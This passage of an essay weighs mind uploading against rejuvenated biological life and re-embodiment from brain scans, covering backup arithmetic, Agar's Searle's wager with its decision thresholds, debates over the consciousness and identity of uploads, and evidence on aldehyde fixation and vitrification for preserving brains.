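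If either a shared risk or the risk to a single body fell fast enough, there would be a chance of surviving for ever. If a superintelligence halved a biological person's 0.07% yearly risk of death every century, the yearly risks would add up to about 0.1 over all future time, giving a 90% chance of never dying. The halving couldn't continue for ever, because a body in one place will always be vulnerable to something. But if the risk stopped falling at one in a million per year, the person would have roughly the same prospects as the upload with three copies. Bostrom's 1,400 years and the upload's million differ partly because the first is based on today's accident rate and the second on excellent engineering.

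### Backups for people who stay biological

A person can have backups without living as software. They would keep a stored scan and, if something killed them, return in a new biological brain and body (re-embodiment). Cryonicists, who preserve people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, have long considered this. *Revival of Alcor Patients*, an imagined account of how future doctors revived a cryonics organisation's clients, gives three methods: repairing the tissue in place, scanning its molecules and restoring it, or emulating it. Cryonics magazine (2018) describes a scenario by Ralph Merkle in which a scan destroys the preserved brain, software repairs the data, and the person returns in biological form. Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* quotes a comparison of a preserved brain to a book set in a block of resin, which cannot be opened again but could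 be sliced up, scanned and reprinted.

The same backup arithmetic applies here, because a stored scan is data whether it ends up in a computer or in a new brain. The living brain counts as an extra copy. If re-embodiment works, three well-kept scans give a biological person the same million years as an upload, with a new body about every 1,400 years.

The difficulty is keeping the scans up to date. An upload can save its current state as easily as any other file, so an accident might cost it an hour. A biological person needs a scan that leaves the brain intact, and physics may not allow one. There are two ways round this:

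- **Scan only after a fatal accident.** A stopped heart leaves the brain's structure in place for a while. If technicians could scan nine out of ten people in time, only the tenth death would be final, and Bostrom's mean would rise to about 14,000 years with no scan of a healthy brain. *Structural brain preservation* points out that some injuries and diseases would kill outright even if ageing were reversible, so this option would have its uses.
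- **Rebuild on a schedule.** Every fifty years, say, technicians could scan the brain destructively, store the record and build a new brain from it. A later accident would cost the person 25 years of memories on average, or less than 2% of a life in which such accidents come once in 1,400 years.

Scheduled rebuilding gives the full protection of backups, but it destroys a healthy brain each time, which should worry anyone who doubts that a copy is the same person. Building a brain to order may also be harder than simulating one. For lifespan alone, then, uploading has an advantage only if copying a running mind is much easier than copying a living brain. That seems likely, but a superintelligence might change it.

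### Theft, coercion and deletion

Keeping many copies of a mind guards against loss but makes theft easier. A person survives if one copy survives, and lost copies can be replaced. But they keep control of their mind only if nobody steals any copy, because there is no comparable way to undo a theft. If each copy had a one in 100,000 chance of being stolen in a year, a person with three copies would go about 33,000 years on average before the first theft, and would have about thirty thefts in a million years.

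A thief with the right hardware could run a stolen mind, control everything it saw and heard, and make it work. The thief could also question it and, whenever it refused to answer, restart it from the same moment with no memory of the earlier attempts. Kidnappers can do terrible things to biological people too, but they can't duplicate them, and death eventually ends the captivity. The durability that makes copies attractive could remove that limit for a stolen upload.

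Encryption helps, especially for minds in storage. Cryptographers can split a secret into five pieces so that any three rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. If each piece has a one in a thousand chance of being lost each year, the chance of losing three in a year is about one in 100 million. With the theft risk above, the chance that thieves get three in a year is about one in 100 trillion, if the thefts are independent and the owner replaces the pieces every year, which makes the old ones useless. But the thefts might well not be independent, because a thief could find one flaw that opens all five stores.

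A running upload is harder to protect than a stored scan. Computers can work on encrypted data, but so slowly that whoever operates the hardware would normally have access to the unencrypted mind whenever it runs. A biological person with a stored scan is safer in this respect, because they expose the scan only when they need a new body. An upload also depends on its operator's goodwill, because the operator can pause, edit or delete it, and a government with authority over every operator could delete all the copies at once. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that a large collection of backups might tempt terrorists, in which case adding copies would increase the shared risk.

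An aligned superintelligence could guard both the copies of backed-up minds and rejuvenated bodies. If it failed, both kinds of person would be in danger.

At the memo's figure of $40,000 an hour, running one emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year, while a living brain does the same thinking on about 20 watts. The cost would have to halve about seventeen times to reach $10 a day, which superintelligent engineers might manage. An upload that ran out of money could at least be paused, whereas a biological person who can't pay for food dies. Storing a mind would cost far less than running it, since the memo's wiring record would fit on about a hundred 20-terabyte hard drives. But somebody would still have to want to restart the paused upload.

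### How much the extra years are worth

A backed-up mind that lives a million years lives about 700 times as long as a rejuvenated body that lasts 1,400. How much better that is depends on how much someone cares about the distant future. Some of Bostrom's models include a discount rate for people who value later years less simply because they come later, and he treats 3% a year as a medium value. With a discount rate *ρ* and a constant death risk *m*, a life of steady quality is worth 1/(*ρ* + *m*) years of present life. At 3%, the rejuvenated body is worth 32.6 such years and the backed-up mind 33.3, a gain of about 2%. Without discounting, the backed-up mind is worth about 700 times as much. A longer life is therefore very little reason to upload for someone who discounts at 3%, but someone who counts all years equally might accept a large risk for it.

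Bostrom rejects the view that seventy years or so is enough for a full life. He argues that old age looks unattractive now because of illness and loneliness, and that rejuvenation would remove much of both. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. Still, he grants that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once.

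A rejuvenated person doesn't have to make that bet soon. At Bostrom's annual death risk of 0.07%, waiting fifty years would mean about a 3.4% chance of dying first, and less if the brain could still be scanned after most fatal accidents. Scanning would probably improve in that time, and other people would have tried uploading. For someone who wants to upload eventually, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly as long as it lowers the risk of uploading by more than 0.07 percentage points.

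## The risk that uploading is death

A backed-up mind might run for a million years, but that helps the person who uploaded only if the upload is conscious and is the same person. If either condition fails, the procedure kills the person and leaves a machine that talks like them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks this possibility should stop anyone with a good biological life ahead from uploading.

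### Searle's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, names his argument after John Searle, who denied that computers can think. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, answering notes in Chinese by looking up each string of characters in a rule book that gives the reply. The people outside take him for a native speaker, although he doesn't understand a word. Searle thinks every computer is in this position, however well it performs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects that computers will think and that people will upload themselves into computers. Agar leaves the dispute open and asks what somebody who is unsure should do, setting out four outcomes.

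| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay biological** | You live with modest enhancements and miss the larger ones | You live with modest enhancements and escape death |
| **Upload and destroy the brain** | You live longer, free of disease and with a far greater intellect | You are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you |

Agar models his argument on Pascal's wager, which holds that because the reward of heaven is infinite, any chance of it, however small, makes it rational to try to believe in God. The payoffs in Agar's table are all finite, so he has to show that the loss is large and the gain is not much larger.

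Agar argues that the loss would be large because people who can upload will probably already have rejuvenation. He expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add years of life faster than patients live them, before anyone can turn a brain into software. Anyone who uploaded would then be risking a very long and healthy life. He grants that uploading could be rational for somebody with terminal cancer and no other treatment.

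To show that the gain is limited, Agar compares two lottery tickets. One gives a one-in-ten chance of $1 million and the other a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first, because a million dollars buys most of what they want. Modest enhancements would likewise be enough for most of our present desires, such as living much longer, learning languages easily and playing better bridge.

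### Levy's objections and Agar's reply

Agar wrote in *Humanity's End* (2010) that the wager requires only that Searle has a nonzero chance of being right. Levy replies in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that a rule against anything that might cause death cannot guide action, because it forbids too much. Crossing the road might kill you, and so might the brain implants Agar recommends, if the brain doesn't divide into replaceable parts as neatly as he assumes. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to be death than Agar allows.

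Levy also accuses Agar of switching between two points of view, according to a summary by the philosopher John Danaher, republished by the IEET, a technology think tank. Agar measures the loss from the viewpoint of a future person with a thousand healthy years ahead, but he measures the gain from ours. Viewpoint can change the choice, since most people would take a certain £1 million over a 1% chance of £150 million, but a multimillionaire might not. Agar anticipates a similar objection and answers that nobody can adopt a superintelligent being's standpoint in advance. That doesn't answer Levy's objection, because a rejuvenated 300-year-old would already have had the modest enhancements and wouldn't need to imagine them.

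Agar concedes in his reply, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), that the size of the risk matters. Danaher explains in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky? (Part Three)* (2014) that Agar now argues the risk is large enough. Agar reasons that when people with the same evidence and no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He imagines an omniscient being who offers a small sum of money if physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is true, and death if it is false. He is fairly sure of physicalism but would not bet his life on it.

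Danaher objects that this only restates the wager. The example also makes refusal too easy, since the prize is a small sum rather than a million years of life.

### How sure you would have to be

Agar never puts figures on the outcomes, as Danaher had pointed out in *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), but the rule is simple. Let *p* be your credence that you would survive uploading, meaning how likely you think it is. Let *B* be the value of your biological life and *U* the value of the uploaded one, and count death as zero. Uploading has the higher expected value when *pU* > *B*, or

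*p* > *B*/*U*.

Suppose a rejuvenated life lasts exactly 1,400 years and an uploaded life exactly a million. The threshold then depends on how the value of a life grows with its length *t* in years. The last column is for a patient who will die in a year unless uploaded.

| Value of a life of *t* years | Credence needed with 1,400 years ahead | Credence needed with one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| *t* (every year counts equally) | 0.14% | 0.0001% |
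| ln(1 + *t*) (each doubling adds about the same) | 52% | 5% |
| 1 − e^(−*t*/1,000) (value levels off after a few thousand years) | 75% | 0.1% |

Agar gives the example of a person who thinks Kurzweil is 80% likely to be right. Agar says the remaining 20% chance that Kurzweil is wrong, or even a smaller one, makes uploading irrational. But 80% is above every threshold in the table, so on these figures his example supports uploading.

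Agar could still be right about people who value distant years less. With the 3% yearly discount from Bostrom's models, the first 1,400 years hold almost all the value of a million years, so the threshold is almost 100% and a credence of 80% is far too low. In the levelling-off formula, replacing 1,000 with anything below about 870 also raises the threshold above 80%. The wager therefore depends on how fast extra years lose value, but Agar's lottery-ticket example shows only that they lose some value.

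There is a principled reason to use the levelling-off formula. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, consider the view that you have reason to care about a future self in proportion to the psychological links between you, such as memories. They suppose that each year keeps a fraction *w* of the psychology of the year before, so that after *n* years the link has strength *w*^*n*. A life of *x* equally good years is then worth

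*w* + *w*² + … + *w*^*x* = *w*(1 − *w*^*x*)/(1 − *w*)

years of full concern. If 99.9% of your psychology carries over each year, even an endless life is worth only 999 such years, and the first 1,400 years supply about 753 of them. That gives the 75% threshold again.

This assumes that uploads forget as fast as brains do. If an upload kept 99.99% of its memories each year, an endless life would be worth 9,999 years of full concern and the threshold would drop to about 7.5%. Gustafsson and Kosonen doubt that uploads would keep so much, because each stage of an upload's life has a reason to want the next to remember it but less reason to use memory on stages long past.

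Real lives also vary in length. If the rejuvenated person has a constant 0.07% yearly risk of death instead of a guaranteed 1,400 years, the levelling-off threshold falls to about 59%, since many people would die before reaching 1,400 years.

Agar's 80% was a credence that computers can think, but *p* also has to cover whether the upload is you and whether the procedure works. If you are 80% sure that computers can think, you would have to be about 94% sure of everything else for *p* to reach 75%.

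### Whether the upload would be conscious

Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining a gradual upload that replaces a patient's neurons one by one. Each replacement does exactly what its neuron did, so the patient still behaves normally and says that everything feels the same. If the finished upload has no experiences, the patient's experiences must have disappeared along the way, either all at once or bit by bit.

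Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that replacing a single neuron could end consciousness. If consciousness instead faded gradually, the patient might at some stage see only in black and white, yet still describe a red apple as red and believe that nothing had changed. He finds it hard to accept that a conscious person could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that the patient stays conscious throughout.

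Agar describes the same procedure and suggests it might resemble Alzheimer's disease. A patient whose electronic assistant was good enough to supply every name she forgot might never notice that her mind was shrinking. Agar gives no evidence that fading is likely, but the wager needs only a reasonable chance of it.

Biological naturalists tie consciousness to life. According to Bekkers and Ciaunica's (2026) position paper *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Anil Seth links consciousness to the precarious process of sustaining a metabolism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth also separates consciousness from intelligence because consciousness is not mainly about what a system does. On this view, an upload could prove theorems and tell good jokes without feeling anything.

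Bekkers and Ciaunica go further and call mind uploading "incoherent". They hold that a subject of experience has to be autopoietic, meaning that it continually makes its own parts, as a living body does. A computer's parts are made in a factory. They say that a simulated mind no more has experiences than a simulated kidney filters blood. Chalmers would reply that although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer really is a computer. So the kidney comparison supports their view only if consciousness is more like filtering blood than like computing, which is the point in dispute. Bekkers and Ciaunica also assume that experience is fundamental to reality, which many functionalists would reject. Their test doesn't require carbon, though, so a machine that built itself from raw matter might pass.

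On a third view, whether an upload is conscious depends on the hardware. Under integrated information theory, consciousness requires a particular physical cause-and-effect structure, which standard computers lack, according to Bekkers and Ciaunica. If so, the same emulation might be conscious on one machine and not on another. A perfect program on ordinary processors would not be enough, and engineers might need chips whose physical connections resemble the brain's.

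Even functionalists can doubt that a particular upload is conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) allows that two systems could behave and describe themselves identically but differ in consciousness because of their internal structure. An engineer who took shortcuts to reduce the computing power needed might therefore eliminate the experience without changing the behaviour. The paper adds that if the mind depends partly on the body and its surroundings, the emulation has to include those too.

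In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median estimate was a 90% chance that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100%. But the claim that your upload would be conscious is much stronger than the claim that such computers are possible.

### Whether the upload would be you

On the question of identity, Chalmers gives an argument on each side.

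In the first, technicians upload Dave without harming his brain. A biological Dave wakes up and goes home to his family, and a digital Dave wakes up in a computer. We would naturally say that Dave is the one who went home. But if the digital Dave isn't Dave in this case, destroying the biological brain shouldn't turn him into Dave, so destructive uploading kills the person.

In the second argument, 1% of Dave's brain is replaced each month for a hundred months. Any single month seems unlikely to kill him, so he survives them all and ends up as an upload. The procedure can then be sped up to take hours, minutes or seconds, and no speed seems to be the point at which it becomes fatal. So instant destructive uploading preserves the person.

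The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks the best answer to the first is that Dave splits and survives as both the original and the upload, as people might if surgeons put the two halves of a brain in different bodies. He thinks the best answer to the second is that the person survives through the intermediate stages, which an instant copy lacks. He leans towards survival but isn't sure.

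These answers reflect different theories of what makes somebody the same person over time. Under biological theories, the same living brain or body must continue, so uploading is death. Psychological theories require continuity of memory and character, which an upload could have. Closest-continuer theories say that you become whichever later being is most closely related to you. The digital Dave is Dave only if nobody else has a better claim, so whether he is Dave could depend on whether a technician destroys the original brain.

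Philosophers are divided on whether people survive the teletransporter. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Supporters of psychological theories favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of biological theories favoured death by 70% to 12%. As an illustration, someone with no opinion of their own could use the overall result as their credence. Leaving out the undecided gives about 55% for survival, and multiplying by 90% for consciousness gives about 50%, which is just short of the logarithmic threshold and well short of 75%. Poll results aren't probabilities, but the example shows how much two reasonable doubts can lower the odds when combined.

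The body might matter too. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a worry that a person moved into a generic body would lose abilities learned in the old one. Others reply that long-term memory and personality are in the brain, while the rest of the body mostly supplies passing states such as moods. They conclude that an adequate simulated body would be enough if the emulated brain could adapt to it.

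A superintelligence might build an upload without a complete scan, by working backwards from partial brain images, videos, letters and other people's memories. Chalmers calls this reconstructive uploading. Optimists would see it as waking from a long coma, while pessimists would see it as making a copy. Chalmers thinks people will mostly judge it as they judge uploading from scans, though the AI would have to invent more of the person if the records were poor.

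There may also be no hidden fact about whether you survive uploading. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that survival is a deep further fact, but rather more for the view that it isn't. On the second view, a future being can share your memories, your character or your living brain, and nothing beyond these relations decides whether it is you. Chalmers adds that if we came to care about our uploaded selves as we care about our biological future selves, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival. On this view, *p* in the decision rule would measure how much of what you care about carries over, rather than the chance that you survive.

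### What a superintelligence could find out

Agar grants that minds far beyond ours might solve these problems. But he expects people to reach that level by uploading, so they would have to decide whether to upload before they had the answer. If aligned superintelligence comes first, people can ask it before they decide.

An aligned superintelligence could narrow the question of whether uploading is death by finding out which details of the brain affect what a person does, checking whether an emulation reproduces them, and exposing mistakes in the philosophical arguments. It wouldn't need to prove the answer to help someone decide. Somebody who is 60% confident that they would survive uploading, and who wants to be 75% confident before doing it, would learn enough from an argument that moved them to 80% or down to 30%.

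But surgeons couldn't find out whether replacing part of your brain affects your experience by asking you whether it has changed. If the replacement does the old part's job, you will say no, whether or not anything has faded. If you say yes, the replacement was faulty. Agar imagines an implant that does your arithmetic. As you work out five times five by repeated addition, you are aware of reaching 10, 15 and 20. You couldn't tell whether the implant was thinking or sending results from an unconscious calculation to the conscious part of your mind.

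Asking the uploads doesn't help much either. Kurzweil expects them to make people laugh and cry, and to get angry when anyone doubts them. Searle would predict the same behaviour. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, one respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an emulation enthusiast would, by definition, remain enthusiastic. Likewise, a faithful emulation of a sceptic might well say that the original was dead.

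A conscious superintelligence running on a computer would know from its own case that computers can have experiences, but everyone else would have to rely on its report. An unconscious system might sincerely report the same thing because, as Agar notes, it could examine itself and conclude that it was conscious.

Agar also points out that Greek physics is now a curiosity, while Greek questions about the mind are still open. That is some evidence that better instruments aren't enough to answer them, but little evidence about whether a mind that reasons far better than any philosopher could. Personal identity may be an even harder question. Chalmers says that if survival is a deep fact, philosophy and science may struggle to resolve it. If it isn't, a superintelligence could at best help people work out what they care about.

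### What waiting is worth

Even a partial answer takes time, and at a 0.07% yearly risk of death, somebody who waits a century has about a 7% chance of dying first. The table below compares four plans for somebody who is 80% sure that uploading is survival. The figures are illustrative, and each is a percentage of the value of a million-year life that is certain to be theirs. The third plan assumes that a century of research gives a definite answer. The fourth assumes that the person lives 1,400 biological years before a fatal accident, and that technicians then have a 90% chance of scanning the brain in time.

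| Value of years | Upload now | Never upload | Wait a century for the answer | Upload only after a fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80% | 0.14% | 75% | 72% |
| Logarithmic | 80% | 52% | 86% | 87% |
| Levelling off | 80% | 75% | 89% | 93% |

Waiting is better in the last two rows because the answer might save a biological life that is worth a lot. In the linear row, that life is worth almost nothing compared with a million years, so a 7% chance of missing the upload outweighs the benefit of learning the answer. Someone who values every year equally should wait a century only if the procedure improves enough in that time to raise the chance of survival from 80% to above about 86%.

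Uploading after a fatal accident largely avoids the wager, because the person has no biological life left to lose. A LessWrong post on *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* accepts that Agar has found a real risk but calls it small, and expects uploading to be either non-destructive or done after death. If a scan after death is possible, people also lose less by waiting. If uploading is survival, most people who die during the century could still upload, and if it isn't, uploading earlier would have gained them nothing.

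### What gradual and non-destructive methods change

Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest method and is reasonably confident that people would survive it. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider disagree. They argue that a person can't jump from a brain to a distant computer, and that even gradual uploading includes a moment when the copy comes to life. Chalmers answers that gradual uploading has no such moment, because a complete working mind is present throughout and changes location one neuron at a time.

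If he is right, the gradual method mainly helps with identity. Suppose you are 80% sure an upload would be conscious and 70% sure that an instant copy would be you. Your overall credence is 56%. If gradual replacement raised the second figure to 95%, your overall credence would rise to 76%, just above the highest threshold in the first table. Gradual replacement would not help someone who doubts that an upload would be conscious. On a biological theory, the patient would die slowly during gradual uploading without ever noticing.

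Agar would accept replacements for outlying functions, such as processing visual information, but stop before replacing the parts that do the thinking. A patient can stop a gradual procedure partway but gets no warning of when to do so, because a good replacement feels like no change.

Non-destructive uploading removes the risk of death from Agar's table, but also most of the benefit to the original person. The biological Dave keeps the same brain and lifespan, while the digital Dave gets the million years. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* counts two such systems as two conscious processes, just as two similar brains are not one person. The biological Dave gains only if Chalmers's fission reply is correct and he survives as both. Agar also worries that biological people who remain could hardly keep a stable social compact with uploads whose powers grow ever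 faster.

On Gustafsson and Kosonen's account, the relation that matters runs forwards in time even in fission, so a copy continues the person who went into the scanner but not the person who walked out. If Dave is scanned on Monday and killed on Friday, a backup made from the scan would continue Dave as he was on Monday but would not save the Dave who dies, even if everybody who knew him was glad to have him back.

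## Bringing back people whose brains were preserved

To upload somebody after a fatal accident, technicians would have to keep the brain from decaying until they could scan it. Organisations have already preserved the brains or whole bodies of probably a few hundred people who have died, in case future technology can revive them. Healthy people can weigh uploading against a long biological life, which these people no longer have.

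Advocates of preservation distinguish legal death from information-theoretic death, which happens only when a brain has lost so much structure that nobody could ever work out what was there. They hope to preserve people after the first and before the second.

### Fixation and vitrification

In chemical fixation, technicians pump an aldehyde such as glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels. It bonds the brain's proteins to one another, which halts metabolism almost at once and locks the structure in place. It also stops the tissue from ever working again as it is. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* calls biological revival from this state impossible. Bringing the person back therefore seems to require scanning the fixed brain and reproducing its structure in a computer or new tissue.

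Vitrification aims to keep the tissue itself usable. Ice crystals would tear it, so technicians replace much of its water with cryoprotectants, which harden into a glass when cold enough. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule that each 10 °C drop halves the speed of chemical reactions. By that rule, damage that takes a minute at body temperature would take about twenty years in liquid nitrogen.

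Water leaves the brain faster than cryoprotectants can enter it, so the brain shrinks and can lose half its weight or more. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation (ASC) avoids most of this shrinkage by fixing the brain first. The Register's *Boffins freeze brains, then thaw them* (2016) quotes the procedure: a glutaraldehyde fixative, then rising concentrations of ethylene glycol over several hours, then cold storage.

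| | Fixation, including ASC | Vitrification without fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Wiring, and probably the positions of most large molecules | Cells that might work again |
| Loses | All activity, with no known way to restart it | Much of the brain's water, which makes the wiring hard to trace |
| Best evidence | Pig brains with traceable wiring | Working tissue from mouse brains |
| Likely way back | Scan, then emulate or rebuild | Repair the original, or scan it |

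### How well the wiring survives

In 2010 the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation and offered a prize for preserving a whole brain with its wiring intact, in a form that would last at least a century. A team at the company 21st Century Medicine won both stages with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC). The team received $26,735 for a rabbit brain in 2016, according to Popular Science's *Researchers Have Preserved An Entire Rabbit Brain*, and later $80,000 for a pig brain.

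One of the winners, who later founded the preservation company Nectome, describes the judging in a 2026 post, *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. Hayworth watched the work for three days and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he wasn't observing them. Nobody could image the whole brain, so he chose samples at random from different regions and imaged them himself at 8 and 16 nanometres, fine enough to follow synapses about 100 nanometres wide. He and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images before awarding the prize.

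This is good evidence about anaesthetised animals. But ASC has to begin before death, which no country allows for people, so Nectome spent years adapting the method to start after death. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that pig brains kept their fine structure if the washout began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, but that cells had clearly broken down when it began closer to 18. Nectome plans to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon, where doctors can legally prescribe life-ending drugs, so that a team can start as soon as a doctor confirms death.

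Ordinary deaths rarely allow such timing. Nectome's founder reached a 46-year-old donor about 90 minutes after his death, and considers the donor's brain the best-preserved whole human brain in the world. Some regions had received no fixative, and Hayworth, after looking at the images, did not think the wiring could be traced.

The 14-minute limit may have more to do with circulation than with the loss of memories. The pig researchers describe it as a window for getting fluid through the blood vessels, and a brain that fluid can't reach may not have lost its structure yet. In Vrselja (2019), a pump and a protective blood substitute restored circulation and some cell functions in pig brains up to four hours after death, though without any brain-wide electrical activity. A superintelligence might find a way to rescue brains that today's technicians reach too late, but it couldn't rescue brains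 they have already preserved badly.

The evidence for wiring is weaker in vitrified brains. *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*, a 2026 preprint by Gregory Fahy and others, reports that vitrification can preserve the fine structure of a whole rabbit brain without fixation. A LessWrong review, *Honey I shrunk the brain*, finds the claim promising but unproven. When the team diluted the cryoprotectant partway, the neurons looked more normal, but the reviewer still couldn't always tell whether a shape was one nerve fibre or two. When the team diluted it further, some neurons burst. The team says it has since solved this problem, but has not published the data. (The reviewer has argued for aldehyde fixation in people, and so isn't neutral.)

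The preprint also covers one human, a 73-year-old man with cancer whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died. Biopsies from his brain spent four years in liquid nitrogen. A light microscope showed that the cells regained their general shape after partial rehydration, but it can't show whether the connections between neurons are intact.

### Activity in rewarmed tissue

A vitrified brain would have an advantage if it could simply resume functioning. *Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap, predicted that preserving a whole brain's structure well would come before restoring its function. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) report the best result so far in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*. They took slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, filled them with cryoprotectant, cooled them to −196 °C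 and stored them cold for ten minutes to a week.

After rewarming, the neurons fired and sent signals to one another. The team tested long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that neuroscientists believe underlies learning. A burst of stimulation raised the response to 138% of its earlier level in vitrified slices and to 158% in fresh ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with seven or eight slices in each group, a real loss could easily have gone unnoticed. Oxygen use fell by about a quarter, mostly because the cryoprotectant is toxic.

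German and colleagues also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull. About one attempt in three produced tissue that worked when later sliced. They never restarted a whole brain, and slices normally deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours, so nobody knows how the tissue would have fared after a week. They warn against applying the result to large organs, because their cooling and rewarming method is already near its limit on tissue size. They also think the result has little bearing on cryonics, because their mice had not suffered the damage that comes with dying.

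The experiment shows that vitrified tissue can still undergo the kind of change that learning requires, but not that anything a mouse had already learned survived.

### Whether the memories are still there

Long-term memories don't seem to depend on continuous brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their memories. So memories must have a stable physical basis, but neuroscientists disagree about what it is. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) found wide support for the view that synapses store memories, but no conclusive evidence for it.

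In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about the chances of recovering memories. Of these, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory. About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths. Asked to imagine an animal brain perfectly preserved by ASC, respondents gave a median chance of 41% that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. However, few of them were that undecided, since the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

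The median estimate was also 40% that somebody could use such a brain to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, if the only recordings of brain activity came from other members of its species. With detailed recordings from the animal itself, the median rose to 62%. Probably nobody in storage today left such recordings.

Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists whom the team contacted took part. The specialists were less hopeful about decoding memories, with a median estimate of 30% against the others' 50%, though the gap could be chance. One of the survey's three authors works for a foundation that promotes preservation. Above all, the questions assumed ideal preservation, which the 46-year-old donor did not get. In another survey, more than 300 American doctors gave a median probability of 25.5% that preservation under the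 right conditions could keep enough information for revival, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*.

A superintelligence could test these opinions by teaching a mouse the way through a maze, preserving its brain and trying to read the route from a scan.

### Who is waiting

The Cryonics Institute in Michigan, one of about half a dozen providers, holds more than 250 people, by Formosa Deportiva's count. Many of the people in storage are probably much harder cases than the prize-winning pig. In *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*, Hayworth complained that the procedure cryonics organisations had sold for years had not been shown, even by his minimal standards, to preserve the brain's circuits. He didn't want them to start selling ASC either, and his foundation does not yet support offering any method to patients.

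Some providers have nevertheless moved to fixation. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists it as the standard procedure, at $45,000, with liquid nitrogen reserved for certain cases, such as when fixation isn't possible. The choice of method affects which kinds of revival are open to the person after the transition.

### Repairing the original or rebuilding from a scan

If aligned superintelligence arrives while these people are still in storage, it could upload them or bring them back in one of two other ways.

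One way to revive these patients is molecular repair of the original brain. Tiny machines would mend broken membranes, remove toxic solvents and clear the damage left by dying, perhaps while the brain was still cold, and doctors would then warm it. If this worked, the patient would wake in their own brain, so the revival wouldn't depend on whether a computer can be conscious, and the doubts about copying would mostly disappear. Uploading would add nothing to the revival, but the patient could still choose it later.

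Repair suits vitrified brains best. The mouse results show that at least some brain tissue can survive vitrification and rewarming, so the repairers might have to deal mainly with injuries from dying and from imperfect cooling. A chemically fixed brain would be much harder to repair, because they would have to undo a vast number of chemical bonds, or replace the proteins, without disturbing the structure those bonds hold in place. If they replaced nearly everything, they would in effect be building a new brain in place of the old one, and a person who doubts that a copy would be them might not find this much better than being copied.

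For chemically fixed brains, the more natural alternative to uploading is re-embodiment, which needs the same scan. The two methods differ only after the scan, when the superintelligence either runs the record on a computer or builds living tissue from it.

Uploading might be ready first, since simulating a brain may be easier than building one. But preserved people can wait for repair or re-embodiment at little risk. If, for illustration, storage carried a one in a thousand chance of destruction each year, someone who waited fifty years would have about a 5% chance of being destroyed first. Early uploading would then be the better choice only if its chance of bringing back the right, conscious person were within about five percentage points of the later method's. Few people are that sure about uploading, and a superintelligence guarding the storage could make waiting much safer.

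That leaves uploading for people who asked for it and people who might be impossible to restore as living tissue. It's hard to imagine, though, that a superintelligence could never build a living brain from a scan detailed enough to run as an upload.

### Searle's wager for the dead

Agar argues in his wager that people should not risk a good biological life on a procedure that might kill them. People whose brains were preserved have already lost that life. The rule favours uploading when *p* > *B*/*U*, where *p* is the credence that uploading is survival, *B* is the value of the remaining biological life and *U* is the value of the uploaded life. For preserved people *B* is zero, so any chance of survival favours uploading, provided that the uploaded life would be worth living.

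Aligned AI makes uploading a wager again for people whose brains were preserved, because they could lose a chance at molecular repair. If repair has an 80% chance of restoring someone to a life worth *B*, uploading is the better bet only if *pU* > 0.8*B*. If the value of extra years levels off, a healthy person with 1,400 years ahead needs a credence *p* of about 75%, while the preserved person needs 60%, which is lower but still far from zero.

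The comparison with re-embodiment is different. An upload and a re-embodied person would both come from the same scan. Let *i* be the chance that a person built from the scan is the original and *c* the chance that an emulation is conscious, and suppose that both methods work technically. Uploading is better when

*c* × *i* × *U* > *i* × *B*.

For someone who can be brought back only through a scan, the *i* cancels because the doubt about identity applies equally to uploading and re-embodiment. That leaves the doubt about consciousness, which counts only against uploading. A re-embodied person could also keep the scan as a backup and so might live about as long as an upload, which removes most of the reason to upload despite that doubt.

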